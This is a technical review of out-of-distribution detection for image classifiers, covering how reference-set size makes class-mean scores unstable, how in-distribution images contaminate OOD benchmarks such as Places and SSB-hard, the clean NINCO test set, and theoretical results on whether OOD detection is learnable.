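Lee and Kang also checked the scale of the predictions, because a squared correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true value. The median ratio of measured to predicted instability was between 0.95 and 1.01, although the formula has no parameters fitted to the bootstrap.

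Much of the remaining error arises because resampling can change which class mean is nearest. This happened in 5% to 10% of the resampled sets. Extending the formula to include the second-nearest class raised the R² for CIFAR-100 from 0.820 to 0.922.

These results show that a developer can use the formula instead of resampling 200 times. The formula and the bootstrap both start from the same samples, so the results do not directly show how much scores would differ between separately collected reference sets.

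### The number of samples in each class

The seven DermaMNIST classes average 1,001 reference samples each. When Lee and Kang used this average in the formula instead of each class's own count, R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276. The substitution makes the predicted instability about 3.5 times too low for the class with 80 samples and 2.2 times too high for the one with 4,693. With only the three largest classes, whose sizes differ less, R² fell from 0.974 to 0.756.

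Rare lesions may also look different from common ones, so DermaMNIST alone cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the class. Lee and Kang therefore assigned between 9 and 496 samples to each ImageNet class at random. R² was 0.776 with the actual counts and 0.261 with the average. They also fitted the same classes twice with different numbers of samples:

| Change in samples per class | Predicted increase in instability | Median observed increase |
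|---|---|---|
| 400 to 100 | 2.00 times | 1.96 times |
| 400 to 50 | 2.83 times | 2.73 times |
| 500 to 25 | 4.47 times | 4.20 times |

This is good evidence that the number of samples itself matters. The formula was less accurate for classes with fewer than 30 samples, partly because a mean estimated from so few varies enough to change which class is nearest.

### What this means for rare classes

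DermaMNIST comes from HAM10000, a larger collection of skin images. According to *A novel framework of multiclass skin lesion recognition from dermoscopic images*, HAM10000 contains 6,705 images of moles but only 115 of dermatofibromas, which are benign growths. These are evidently the classes with 4,693 and 80 reference samples in DermaMNIST. If both classes had the same spread, a score measured from the dermatofibroma mean would be about 7.7 times as unstable as one measured from the mole mean.

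New reference samples therefore help most in the smallest classes. Another 100 dermatofibromas would reduce that class's instability by a third, while another 100 moles would reduce theirs by about 1%. Random subsampling is also riskier for rare classes. Keeping a quarter of the samples doubles every class's instability, and doubling adds more where instability is already high.

A class can also contain less independent information than its number of images suggests. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* notes that HAM10000 includes several images of some lesions. If the 80 dermatofibroma images consisted of 40 near-identical pairs, the class would effectively have 40 samples, and its true instability would be about 1.4 times the formula's prediction. The bootstrap would also underestimate the instability, because it draws images independently.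 Drawing whole lesions, with all their images, would avoid this error.

*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) also found duplicates across DermaMNIST's training and test sets and produced a corrected version, DermaMNIST-C. Some of Lee and Kang's ID queries may therefore be near-copies of their reference samples, so repeating the experiment on DermaMNIST-C would be a useful check.

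A score can also include the uncertainty of each class mean. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) does this with a Bayesian model closely related to the relative Mahalanobis distance. When the prior has little influence, the model multiplies the covariance of a class with n samples by about 1 + 1/n. This adds 20% to the variance with five samples but only 1.25% with 80, so it would change few verdicts in DermaMNIST. The model also gives larger classes more weight, which makes it harder for an input near a rare class to pass as in-distribution.

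Letting the covariance differ between classes had a larger effect. Linderman and colleagues estimate each class's covariance partly from its own samples and partly from the other classes. In simulations with 20 samples per class, this improved detection considerably when the classes had different shapes. Results on real images were mixed. On ImageNet-1K, their best version for near-OOD inputs had an AUROC of 81.0% on those inputs, compared with 80.0% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, but 90.7% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 92.6%.

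### Why unfamiliar inputs can have stable scores

Verdict instability does not necessarily increase with distance from the training data. In the formula, σ(u)² is a weighted average of the class's variances along the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. Each weight is the share of the query's squared deviation that lies along that eigenvector.

Suppose a class has a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.25 in each of nine others. ID inputs deviate mostly where the class varies most, so a typical one has about 80% of its squared deviation in the first direction, and its σ(u) is about 2.7. An OOD input that deviates equally in all ten directions has a σ(u) of only about 1.1, so its score is less than half as unstable as the typical ID input's, however far away it lies.

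Lee and Kang found this pattern in their embeddings. Across all queries, the rank correlation between distance from the class mean and σ(u) was −0.31 for CIFAR-100, −0.22 for ImageNet and −0.83 for three-class DermaMNIST. The correlation nearly disappeared when they compared only queries with similar shares of their deviation in the leading directions. The number of leading directions needed for this ranged from one for ImageNet to 100 for DermaMNIST, and the test is less decisive because they chose that number after seeing the results.

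Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) reported earlier evidence for this in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They divided the embedding directions of a CIFAR-10 network into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. With house numbers as OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88.1% using the nine high-variance directions and 94.1% using the other 503, even though classification with those 503 was only 20.5% accurate. But Janiak and colleagues found that the useful directions differ between networks, so this pattern may not hold for other networks.

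### Abstaining on high scores

Developers sometimes treat an OOD score as a measure of uncertainty and have the system abstain on the highest-scoring inputs. Lee and Kang tested whether this leaves verdicts that are more reproducible. They kept between 50% and 100% of the queries, always those with the lowest scores, and averaged the instability of the retained queries over this range. The table shows the percentage difference from abstaining at random:

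| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | DermaMNIST, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of distances within the assigned class | −7.0 | −8.8 | −19.7 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | −5.6 | −6.8 | −19.7 |
| Energy | +2.0 | +3.0 | −14.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | +2.3 | +1.9 | −6.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9 | +3.2 | +13.1 |

On all three datasets, the remaining verdicts were less stable after abstaining on queries with a high Mahalanobis distance than after abstaining at random. The two-query example shows how this can happen. The queries (3, 0) and (0, 3) have Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 6. With 400 samples, their instabilities are 0.15 and 0.025. Abstaining on the query with the higher distance leaves the one with an instability of 0.15, while abstaining on one of the two at random leaves an average instability of 0.0875.

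Energy and softmax did better on DermaMNIST because its classes contain different numbers of images. A classifier trained on such unequal classes tends to favour the larger ones, which also have the most stable means.

Lee and Kang also correlated 11 existing scores with instability. In the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tests, nine of them, including k-NN, tended to be highest where instability was lowest. Developers can check whether a score behaves this way on their own data by correlating it with the formula's predictions, without resampling or query labels. The direction of this correlation matched the bootstrap result in 65 of 66 combinations of score and reference set, as expected when the formula is accurate.

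These results are less useful for deciding when a detector should abstain than they appear in the table, because the experiment averages instability and ignores the margin, which is the distance between an input's score and the threshold. A far-OOD input with a very high score usually has a large margin, so its verdict is unlikely to change even if its score is unstable. To keep its verdicts reproducible, a detector should abstain when the margin is small compared with the instability.

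Second, every row measures the instability of the class-mean score, not of the score used to abstain. Lee and Kang acknowledge that they did not resample the 11 scores separately. This could change the conclusion for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance matrix to rescale every direction to a standard deviation of 1. If the classes share a known covariance, the distance has an instability of about 1/√n_c in every direction, so both queries in the example would have an instability of 0.05. Estimating the covariance adds further error, which tends to grow with the distance.

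The formula does not apply to k-NN either. With k = 1, a query's score may depend on a single stored sample, which is missing from about 37% of the resampled sets. If the next-nearest sample is much farther away, the score can jump instead of varying smoothly.

### Other embeddings and earlier work

The link between high scores and stability also depends on the network. Lee and Kang repeated the 66 comparisons with embeddings from CLIP, ResNet-50 and DINOv3. The direction of the correlation stayed the same in 63 cases with CLIP, 62 with ResNet-50 and 64 with DINOv3. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, k-NN and the Mahalanobis distance were practically uncorrelated with instability. The formula still fit fairly well, with R² between 0.66 and 0.97.

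The work is a preprint from September 2026, and as of early October, nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent test. The formula for the class mean is the most secure part because it follows from standard statistics. The findings about abstention need to be replicated, preferably by resampling each detector's own score.

Lee and Kang write that nobody had measured how much a finite reference set affects OOD scores. Earlier work had already studied the closely related question of whether an anomaly verdict would change if the training data were redrawn. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) uses ExCeeD, a measure that keeps an input's score fixed and estimates how often a threshold set on redrawn training scores would flag that input.

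Suppose a detector's threshold flags the top 10% of training scores, and an input scores higher than 95 of 100 training samples. ExCeeD gives a 93% probability that the detector would also flag the input if the training set were redrawn. If the input scores higher than 950 of 1,000 samples, the probability is practically 100%. Perini and Davis's detector abstains when the probability is too far from both 0 and 1, for instance between 1.8% and 98.2%, so it would abstain in the first case but not in the second.

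ExCeeD measures how much the threshold moves, and Lee and Kang measure how much the score moves. A new reference set can change both, so either measure alone may understate the chance that a verdict will be reversed.

### Reproducible but wrong

A score that identifies reproducible verdicts may be bad at identifying correct ones. On CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang also measured how often the classifier mislabelled the ID images that remained after abstention. Compared with random abstention, abstaining based on the maximum softmax probability reduced the average error by about two thirds, while abstaining based on the spread of distances within the assigned class, which had been the best choice for stability, raised it by 29%.

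An OOD verdict can likewise be stable and wrong. Suppose the network maps a picture of an apple to (0, 0.5), close to the mean of the bird class in the two-dimensional example. With 400 reference samples, its distance is 0.5 and its instability is 0.025, so at a threshold of 3.2 the detector would accept the apple with practically every resampled reference set. Adding more birds to the reference set would make this verdict more stable without correcting it.

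## In-distribution images in out-of-distribution test sets

ID and OOD test sets must not share any classes, or the benchmark will count correct decisions as errors. For images, this means that no OOD test image may show a training class, even in the background. An OOD test set that includes such images has test-set contamination.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes two forms of contamination in tests with ImageNet-1K as ID data. Categorical contamination occurs when a test class overlaps with an ID class. For example, the scene collection Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class called "hay", so practically every hayfield photograph shows an ID class. In incidental contamination, the test class is not an ID class, but individual images contain ID objects. For example, "sky" is not an ImageNet class, but a photograph of the sky may show an aeroplane,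 which is an ImageNet class.

Comparing lists of class names keeps only some ID images out of a test set. An earlier group had removed four classes, including "honeycombed" and "bubbly", from Textures because they matched ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in 20.0% of the remaining images, compared with 25.6% in the full set. Many images in the class "striped", for instance, show zebras.

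Class hierarchies don't solve the problem either. Several OOD test sets take their images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the ImageNet-1K classes. Both take their classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Excluding every class above or below an ID class in this tree would still leave "police dog", which is neither above nor below any other dog class. Most of its photographs show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

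### How many images are affected

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the FPR95 of an ideal detector that rejects every truly OOD image and accepts 95% of the ID images in the test set.

| Test set | Images showing an ID class | FPR95 of an ideal detector |
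|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

Species contains photographs of living things that are supposedly absent even from ImageNet-21K, but its largest group, fungi, mostly coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". The two halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, SSB-easy and SSB-hard, take their classes from ImageNet-21K. One of these classes is "rainbow lorikeet", although ImageNet-1K already has "lorikeet".

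With samples of 400, the larger percentages are accurate to within about five percentage points, so chance could explain the order of Places and Species but not the difference between either of them and the iNaturalist plants.

### How contamination changes FPR95

Let c be the share of test images that show an ID class, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. The true FPR is f. Of 1,000 test images, the detector accepts 1,000·c·a that show an ID class and 1,000·(1 − c)·f that do not. The benchmark counts both groups as errors, so

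measured FPR = c·a + (1 − c)·f.

The measured false positive rate (FPR) rises as a detector accepts more of the ID images in an OOD test set, although accepting them is correct. This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose half of the test images show an ID class. Detector A accepts 90% of those and 20% of the OOD images. Detector B accepts 60% and 30%, so it is worse on both groups. Yet A has a measured FPR of 45% + 10% = 55%, and B has 30% + 15% = 45%.

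This can happen even when both thresholds are set to accept 95% of ID images, because that figure applies to the ordinary ImageNet test images, most of which show their object prominently. The ID objects in an OOD test set are often small, partly hidden or in the background, and detectors differ in how many they recognise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and the weaker ResNet-50, both using the maximum softmax probability as the score. Both networks accept 95% of ID images at a threshold of 38%. In a photograph of an empty desert road, the transformer recognises a pole, an ImageNet class, with a probability above the threshold, and the benchmark counts this as an error. The ResNet-50 gives no class a probability above the threshold, so it rejects the photograph, and the benchmark counts this as a correct OOD detection.

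They also measured the effect directly by testing a transformer on the 400 images from a set before and after removing the ID images. On Species, FPR fell by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax baseline and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent false positives contained an ID object.

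The measured FPR exceeds f by c·(a − f). This inflation is largest for detectors that accept many ID images and few OOD ones, which is why the better detector gained more. With c = 57% on Species, the drops in FPR imply that a − f was about 58 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 45 points for the baseline, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

### Why the true rate is hard to recover

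Sun and colleagues write that their ImageNet test sets have "non-overlapping categories" with the training data. One of these sets is the Places collection in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found 59.5% ID images. On it, the nearest-neighbour detector with a contrastively trained network had an FPR95 of 59.15%. Neither paper reports what this implies for the true rate, but the formula gives f for any assumed value of a:

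f = (0.5915 − 0.595·a) / 0.405.

| ID images accepted (a) | True FPR (f) |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 6% |
| 80% | about 29% |
| 70% | about 43% |
| 50% | about 73% |

The detector in the top row of the table is excellent, and nearly all of its apparent errors are correct decisions. The one in the bottom row is poor and also fails to recognise half of the ID images, yet both produce the same published figure. Any true rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with that figure, depending on where a falls between 31% and 99%. Even knowing a would not determine the true rate exactly, because c is an estimate. If c were 55% instead of 59.5%, the true rate in the top row would be about 15% instead of 6%.

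An a of 95% is probably too generous. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on the same Places collection with EVA02-L, a strong transformer. NNGuide had the lowest FPR95, at 25.3%. Even if all the images it accepted showed an ID class, it would have accepted only 25.3/59.5, or about 43%, of the ID images. The detector with the lowest FPR95 on such a set can therefore be one that rejects many images of known objects.

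Some published comparisons remain meaningful despite contamination. Since a must be between 0 and 1, the true FPR is at least (measured − c)/(1 − c) and at most measured/(1 − c). On Textures, where c = 25.6%, k-NN's measured FPR of 10.90% on an ordinary ResNet-50 implies a true FPR of at most 15%. ODIN's 50.23% on the same network implies at least 33%. k-NN's advantage on Textures is therefore real, even though it must have rejected more than half of the images that show an ImageNet class.

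### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to provide a clean test set. It has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, and the rest come from collections of food, everyday objects and scenes, or from websites such as Flickr.

They first checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. An ImageNet class can have several names, and an OOD class had to fall outside all of them. Sumatran orangutans did not qualify because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class, even though the scientific name in the same label refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals qualified because they are not sea lions.

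The three researchers then inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, they displayed beside each image the five classes that a transformer rated most probable. They removed any image in which an ID object was even partly visible. They also removed ambiguous images and images that did not show the intended object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

Inspecting only the images a detector accepts would save time but bias the measured FPR. Suppose half of 1,000 test images show an ID class, and the detector accepts 80% of those and 20% of the OOD images. Removing the 400 accepted ID images leaves 600 images, of which the detector accepts 100. The measured FPR is then 17%, below the true 20%, because the 100 ID images the detector wrongly rejected still count as correctly rejected OOD images.

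Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. They computed the FPR for each OOD class and averaged over the 64 classes, so a class with many images did not count for more. The table gives the result in percent for four of the networks:

| Network and training data | Max. softmax | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1K | 51.9 | 62.7 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
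| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet-1K | 47.2 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1K only | 69.5 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 72.4 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 69.5 |

k-NN was worse than the softmax baseline on 15 of the 26 networks, so contamination does not explain its weak results on near-OOD images. The relative Mahalanobis distance beat the baseline on 22. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance gave the best single result, but was worse than the baseline on several networks. (None of these versions normalised the embeddings.)

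The averages hide large differences between classes. The best detector, the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ViT-B, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of donuts, confusing them with bagels. The fur seal photographs contain enough information to avoid this mistake, since a transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of them correctly.

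Some rankings also changed. With a pretrained ViT-B, the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place on the older test sets to second on NINCO. Cleaning cannot explain all of these changes, because NINCO also contains different classes. But Bitterwolf and colleagues reached similar overall conclusions on cleaned samples of the older sets, which suggests that the choice of classes was not the only reason.

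Those cleaned samples contain 2,715 images from eleven test sets and make it easier to isolate the effect of contamination. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors with EVA02-L, the best one had an FPR95 of 12.2% on the cleaned images. Their results for the eleven full sets average about 20%, with the sets weighted roughly as in the cleaned collection. This comparison favors the full sets, because the average uses the best detector for each one separately.

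A second clean test set is ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as manually curated, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. It is much larger than NINCO and about equally difficult for EVA02-L, whose best FPR95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO.

### Errors in manual inspection

People also make mistakes when they look for ID objects. Annotators for ReImageNet, which relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, marked 474 as showing no ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these images using reverse image search and a multimodal language model. They confirmed 205 as OOD, found an ImageNet object in 197 (41.6%), and could not decide on the other 72.

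These images were unusually difficult, so the error rate in NINCO is probably much lower, especially since Bitterwolf and colleagues left out ambiguous cases. But if the transformer's suggestions influenced what the researchers noticed, any remaining ID objects are likely to be ones that current classifiers also miss.

ReImageNet also revealed the opposite contamination, OOD images in an ID test set. All 655 images in Rozumnyi and colleagues' Fi-ImageNet-1k test set come from the ImageNet validation set, including some that the annotators had marked only as uncertain.

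This error has a much smaller effect on FPR95, because 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set. Even if a detector rejected all of them, a threshold that accepts 95% of the whole set would accept 96.3% of the images that are truly ID. The threshold would be slightly too lenient, and the measured FPR would be slightly too high.

### Contaminated sets that remain in use

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes NINCO, but pairs it with SSB-hard. Its standard tests use these datasets:

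| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the ID classes. The first version of *OpenOOD* had already left out 1,207 TinyImageNet images. The ImageNet-1K test has no comparable correction for SSB-hard, which supplies 49,000 of its 54,879 near-OOD images. Based on the inspected sample, about 20,000 of those SSB-hard images show an ImageNet class.

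ImageNet-200 uses only 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes as ID data. An SSB-hard image is contaminated in this test only if it shows an object from one of those 200 classes, so the share of contaminated images should be lower than 41.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked only against the full set of 1,000 classes.

Contamination can also distort the division of the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD, which is based on detector performance. Correctly accepting the ID images in a contaminated set lowers a detector's score, so the set can look harder than it is. SSB-hard contains many classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes, but difficulty only partly explains detectors' low scores on it.

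AUROC has a similar problem. If the ID images in SSB-hard scored like ordinary ImageNet images, the ordinary images would outscore them only half the time, and a detector that made no other errors would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.416/2, or about 79%. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector on EVA02-L reached 92.7%. With 41.6% contamination, this is possible only if ordinary ImageNet images outscored the ID images in SSB-hard at least 82% of the time. Part of the high AUROC therefore comes from giving low scores to images that show known objects.

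OpenOOD v1.5 did correct a different overlap, which affected methods that train on example OOD images. In the first version, some classes of these training images also appeared in the OOD test sets, so a network could learn to recognise the test classes directly, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The new version uses separate classes for OOD training and testing.

Researchers still use the contaminated sets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) and Lee and Kang (2026) both use SSB-hard and Textures alongside NINCO. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty in machine learning, also offers SSB-hard and describes the dataset's classes as disjoint from those of ImageNet-1K.

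*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, also warns of categorical and incidental contamination. *NegRefine* (2025) tests its detector on the 2,715 cleaned images and on NINCO. Reporting results on clean images alongside those on the full sets lets readers compare new work with older papers and see how much contamination affects the ranking of detectors.

### Overlap in object-detection benchmarks

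Incidental contamination is an even greater risk for object detectors, which draw a box around every object they recognise. Their test images usually contain several objects, and any of them may belong to a training class.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) examines the benchmark used in most work on OOD object detection. Its ID data are Pascal-VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and BDD100k, which has driving scenes. The OOD images come from two general collections, COCO and Open Images. Every box the network draws in these images counts as a mistake that the OOD score should reject, on the assumption that the images contain no ID object.

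Montoya and colleagues found people in the OOD images, some labelled and some not. They also found dining tables, which are a Pascal-VOC class. The labels of those images listed the spoons, glasses and food but not the tables, so a search of the labels would have missed them. If the network correctly recognises such a table and the OOD score marks the box as in-distribution, the benchmark counts this as an error.

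Cleaning does not fix another flaw in the benchmark, which computes FPR95 and AUROC only from the boxes that the network draws. An unknown object without a box therefore has no effect on the result. With BDD100k as ID data, one standard network drew no boxes in 59% of the Open Images test images. In another example, the network misses camels but labels something else as a car. Rejecting the false car improves the score, even though the camels remain undetected.

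To build a cleaner benchmark, Montoya and colleagues first removed images whose labels included an ID class, then inspected the remaining images for unlabelled ID objects. They added new images for the Pascal-VOC tests and divided those tests into near and far groups. The BDD100k tests form a third group, called "farther" because their images resemble the training data least. The finished benchmark contains 7,767 images.

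They also measured how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. On average, methods correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near groups. In the farther group, methods that use the network's outputs found about 3%, and those that use its embeddings found about 9%. FPR95 and AUROC showed no consistent difference between the groups, because they do not count objects that the network did not detect.

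## What disjoint test sets can and cannot show

Removing every OOD test image that shows a training class makes the ID and OOD test sets disjoint by class. Two datasets can also be disjoint in the sense that they share no samples, or in the sense that their distributions do not overlap, so that no input could come from both. A pair of datasets can meet one of these conditions and fail another:

| Pair of datasets | Classes | Samples | Distributions of images |
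|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and new photographs of dogs | Same | Disjoint | Same |
| Photographs and pencil sketches of dogs | Same | Disjoint | Disjoint |
| Tiny thumbnails of huskies and of wolves | Disjoint | Disjoint | Overlapping |

Experimenters can inspect two sets of photographs for shared classes or images, but they can't determine this way whether the underlying distributions overlap, because two finite sets rarely share an image even when they come from the same distribution.

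### When the distributions overlap

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a detector that learns only from ID data can approach the best possible performance as those data grow. At test time, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an unknown OOD distribution. If R_in is a detector's average error on ID inputs and R_out its average error on OOD inputs, its overall risk is

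R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out.

The theory starts from a set of possible ID and OOD distributions and a family of models, such as all networks of a certain size. Detection is learnable if the expected risk of some training algorithm approaches the lowest risk in the family, at a rate that holds for every distribution in the set and every α. This requires a single detector that does almost as well on each kind of input, ID and OOD, as the best detector for that kind alone.

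When ID and OOD inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. Suppose huskies are ID and wolves are OOD, and half of the thumbnails of each are the same grey blur, while the rest are easy to tell apart. A detector that accepts the blur misses half of the wolves, and one that rejects it flags half of the huskies. If 10% of the inputs are wolves (α = 10%), accepting the blur has a risk of 5% and rejecting it has a risk of 45%. If α is 90%, the two risks are reversed. The training images are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help the developer choose.

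Fang and colleagues prove that overlap between ID and OOD inputs rules out learning whenever the family of models can reach zero error on each group separately. A family that includes "accept everything" and "reject everything" meets this condition if ID images have only one class. If there are several ID classes and they overlap, some error on ID inputs is unavoidable. Fang and colleagues conjecture that learning may then be possible in special cases.

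In the theorem, "not learnable" means there is no guarantee of approaching the lowest possible risk. A detector can still be useful without that guarantee. The one in the example still separates the thumbnails that are not blurs.

AUROC does not depend on α, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that overlap causes a similar problem for it. Suppose half of the ID images are identical blurs and half are identical grey squares. The best ranking puts blurs lowest if all OOD images are blurs, and squares lowest if all OOD images are grey squares. Each ranking has an AUROC of 0.75 in the case it suits but only 0.25 in the other, and the ID data do not indicate which case applies.

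### Why disjoint distributions are not enough

Fang and colleagues also found that learning can be impossible when the distributions do not overlap. Any finite sample of ID inputs leaves gaps, and the developer doesn't know whether more data would fill a gap with ID inputs or whether OOD inputs lie there.

The neural networks in their analysis can learn under every possible pair of disjoint distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee for a training set of 50,000. Learning is also possible if there are finitely many candidate ID distributions and, for each one, a single detector comes close to the lowest error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

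*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by showing that it holds for any family of models, even if the number of samples needed may vary from one distribution to another. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a sufficiently simple family would be enough for learning if it contained a perfect detector. For every learning method, there is some pair of disjoint distributions on which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk of accepting every input.

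These are worst cases, and detection is easier if a gap of known width τ separates the ID and OOD inputs. Every input within τ of an ID training sample is then ID. A k-NN detector with k = 1 that accepts exactly those inputs never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as its reference set grows. Fang and colleagues note that, with such a gap, the k-NN detector of Sun and colleagues also approaches the lowest possible risk if the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the ID classes are learnable.

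However, the reference set may have to be very large. Suppose ID inputs lie between 0 and 10 on a line and τ is 1. Once each of the ten unit intervals contains a reference sample, the detector accepts every ID input. If the inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 10, covering the cube the same way takes a sample in each of more than 10^20 small cells.

A developer also rarely knows τ. A threshold chosen to accept 95% of ID inputs may be larger than the gap, and the detector then loses its guarantee against OOD inputs. Common benchmarks may not even have a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of separated data, but about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed an ImageNet class.

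There may be no gap between near-OOD and ID inputs. Fang and colleagues describe the learnability of near-OOD detection as an open question, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide a partial answer. If the OOD density is zero at every ID input and cannot change abruptly, it must be small near those inputs. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the density changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then at most 1% of OOD inputs lie within 0.1 of a given ID sample, so accepting every input in that neighbourhood as ID adds little error. With many reference samples, the neighbourhoods must be smaller to keep the total error low.

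### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

A sketch of a dog shows a known class but comes from a different distribution than the training photographs. Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag it. In the Semantically Coherent OOD benchmark of 2021, a picture of a known class counts as in-distribution whatever its source. ImageNet-OOD, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, is also designed to separate new classes from changes of style.

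Anirudh and Thiagarajan, who developed the AMP score, define OOD inputs more broadly, to include known classes under changed conditions. In their test with blurred ImageNet photographs, AMP therefore scored well by rejecting images of known classes that looked different, whereas a detector loses points on the Semantically Coherent benchmark for rejecting images of known classes from another dataset.

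Sorting images by content seems to make detection harder. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AMP's FPR95 on the Semantically Coherent benchmark was more than twice its average on six ordinary OOD datasets. The energy score's FPR95 was also higher, by about half. The two tests used different networks and images, so the sorting may explain only part of the increase. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plain softmax score remains competitive with more elaborate methods on ImageNet-OOD.

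Li and colleagues give practical reasons for not flagging a change of style. A hospital usually wants a classifier to work on scans from another hospital's machines, and designers build networks to ignore irrelevant changes such as an object's position. Training a network to be unsure of unfamiliar images can make it less robust to such changes. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with additional outlier images, detection of new classes improved in most tests, but accuracy on known classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

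The case for flagging such inputs is that the classifier may mislabel them. In the anchoring experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified about two thirds of the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images. A detector that accepts all of these images is right under the class-based definition, but the system will then use the classifier's wrong labels.

Whether a detector should flag a sketch depends on whether the classifier can label sketches correctly. A benchmark with only the labels "ID" and "OOD" cannot account for that, so experimenters should report results for new classes and changed conditions separately, along with the classifier's accuracy under the changed conditions.

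A language test by Li and colleagues illustrates the risk of combining them. They used a model that decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and treated a second collection of sentence pairs, SNLI, as OOD. A detector based on the model's uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the SNLI examples as in-distribution. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so these acceptances are not errors under the class-based definition. The detector also accepted more than 92% of the examples in QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, so the shared labels do not explain the whole failure.

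### Deciding which classes are new

Even the class-based definition requires a judgement about when two classes are the same. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) uses the 365 scene classes of Places365 as ID data and ImageNet as the main source of OOD images. A scene classifier might label an image from ImageNet's "alp" class a mountain, or one from ImageNet's "bed" class a bedroom. Both labels are acceptable, but a benchmark that treats all of ImageNet as OOD would penalize the detector for accepting these images.

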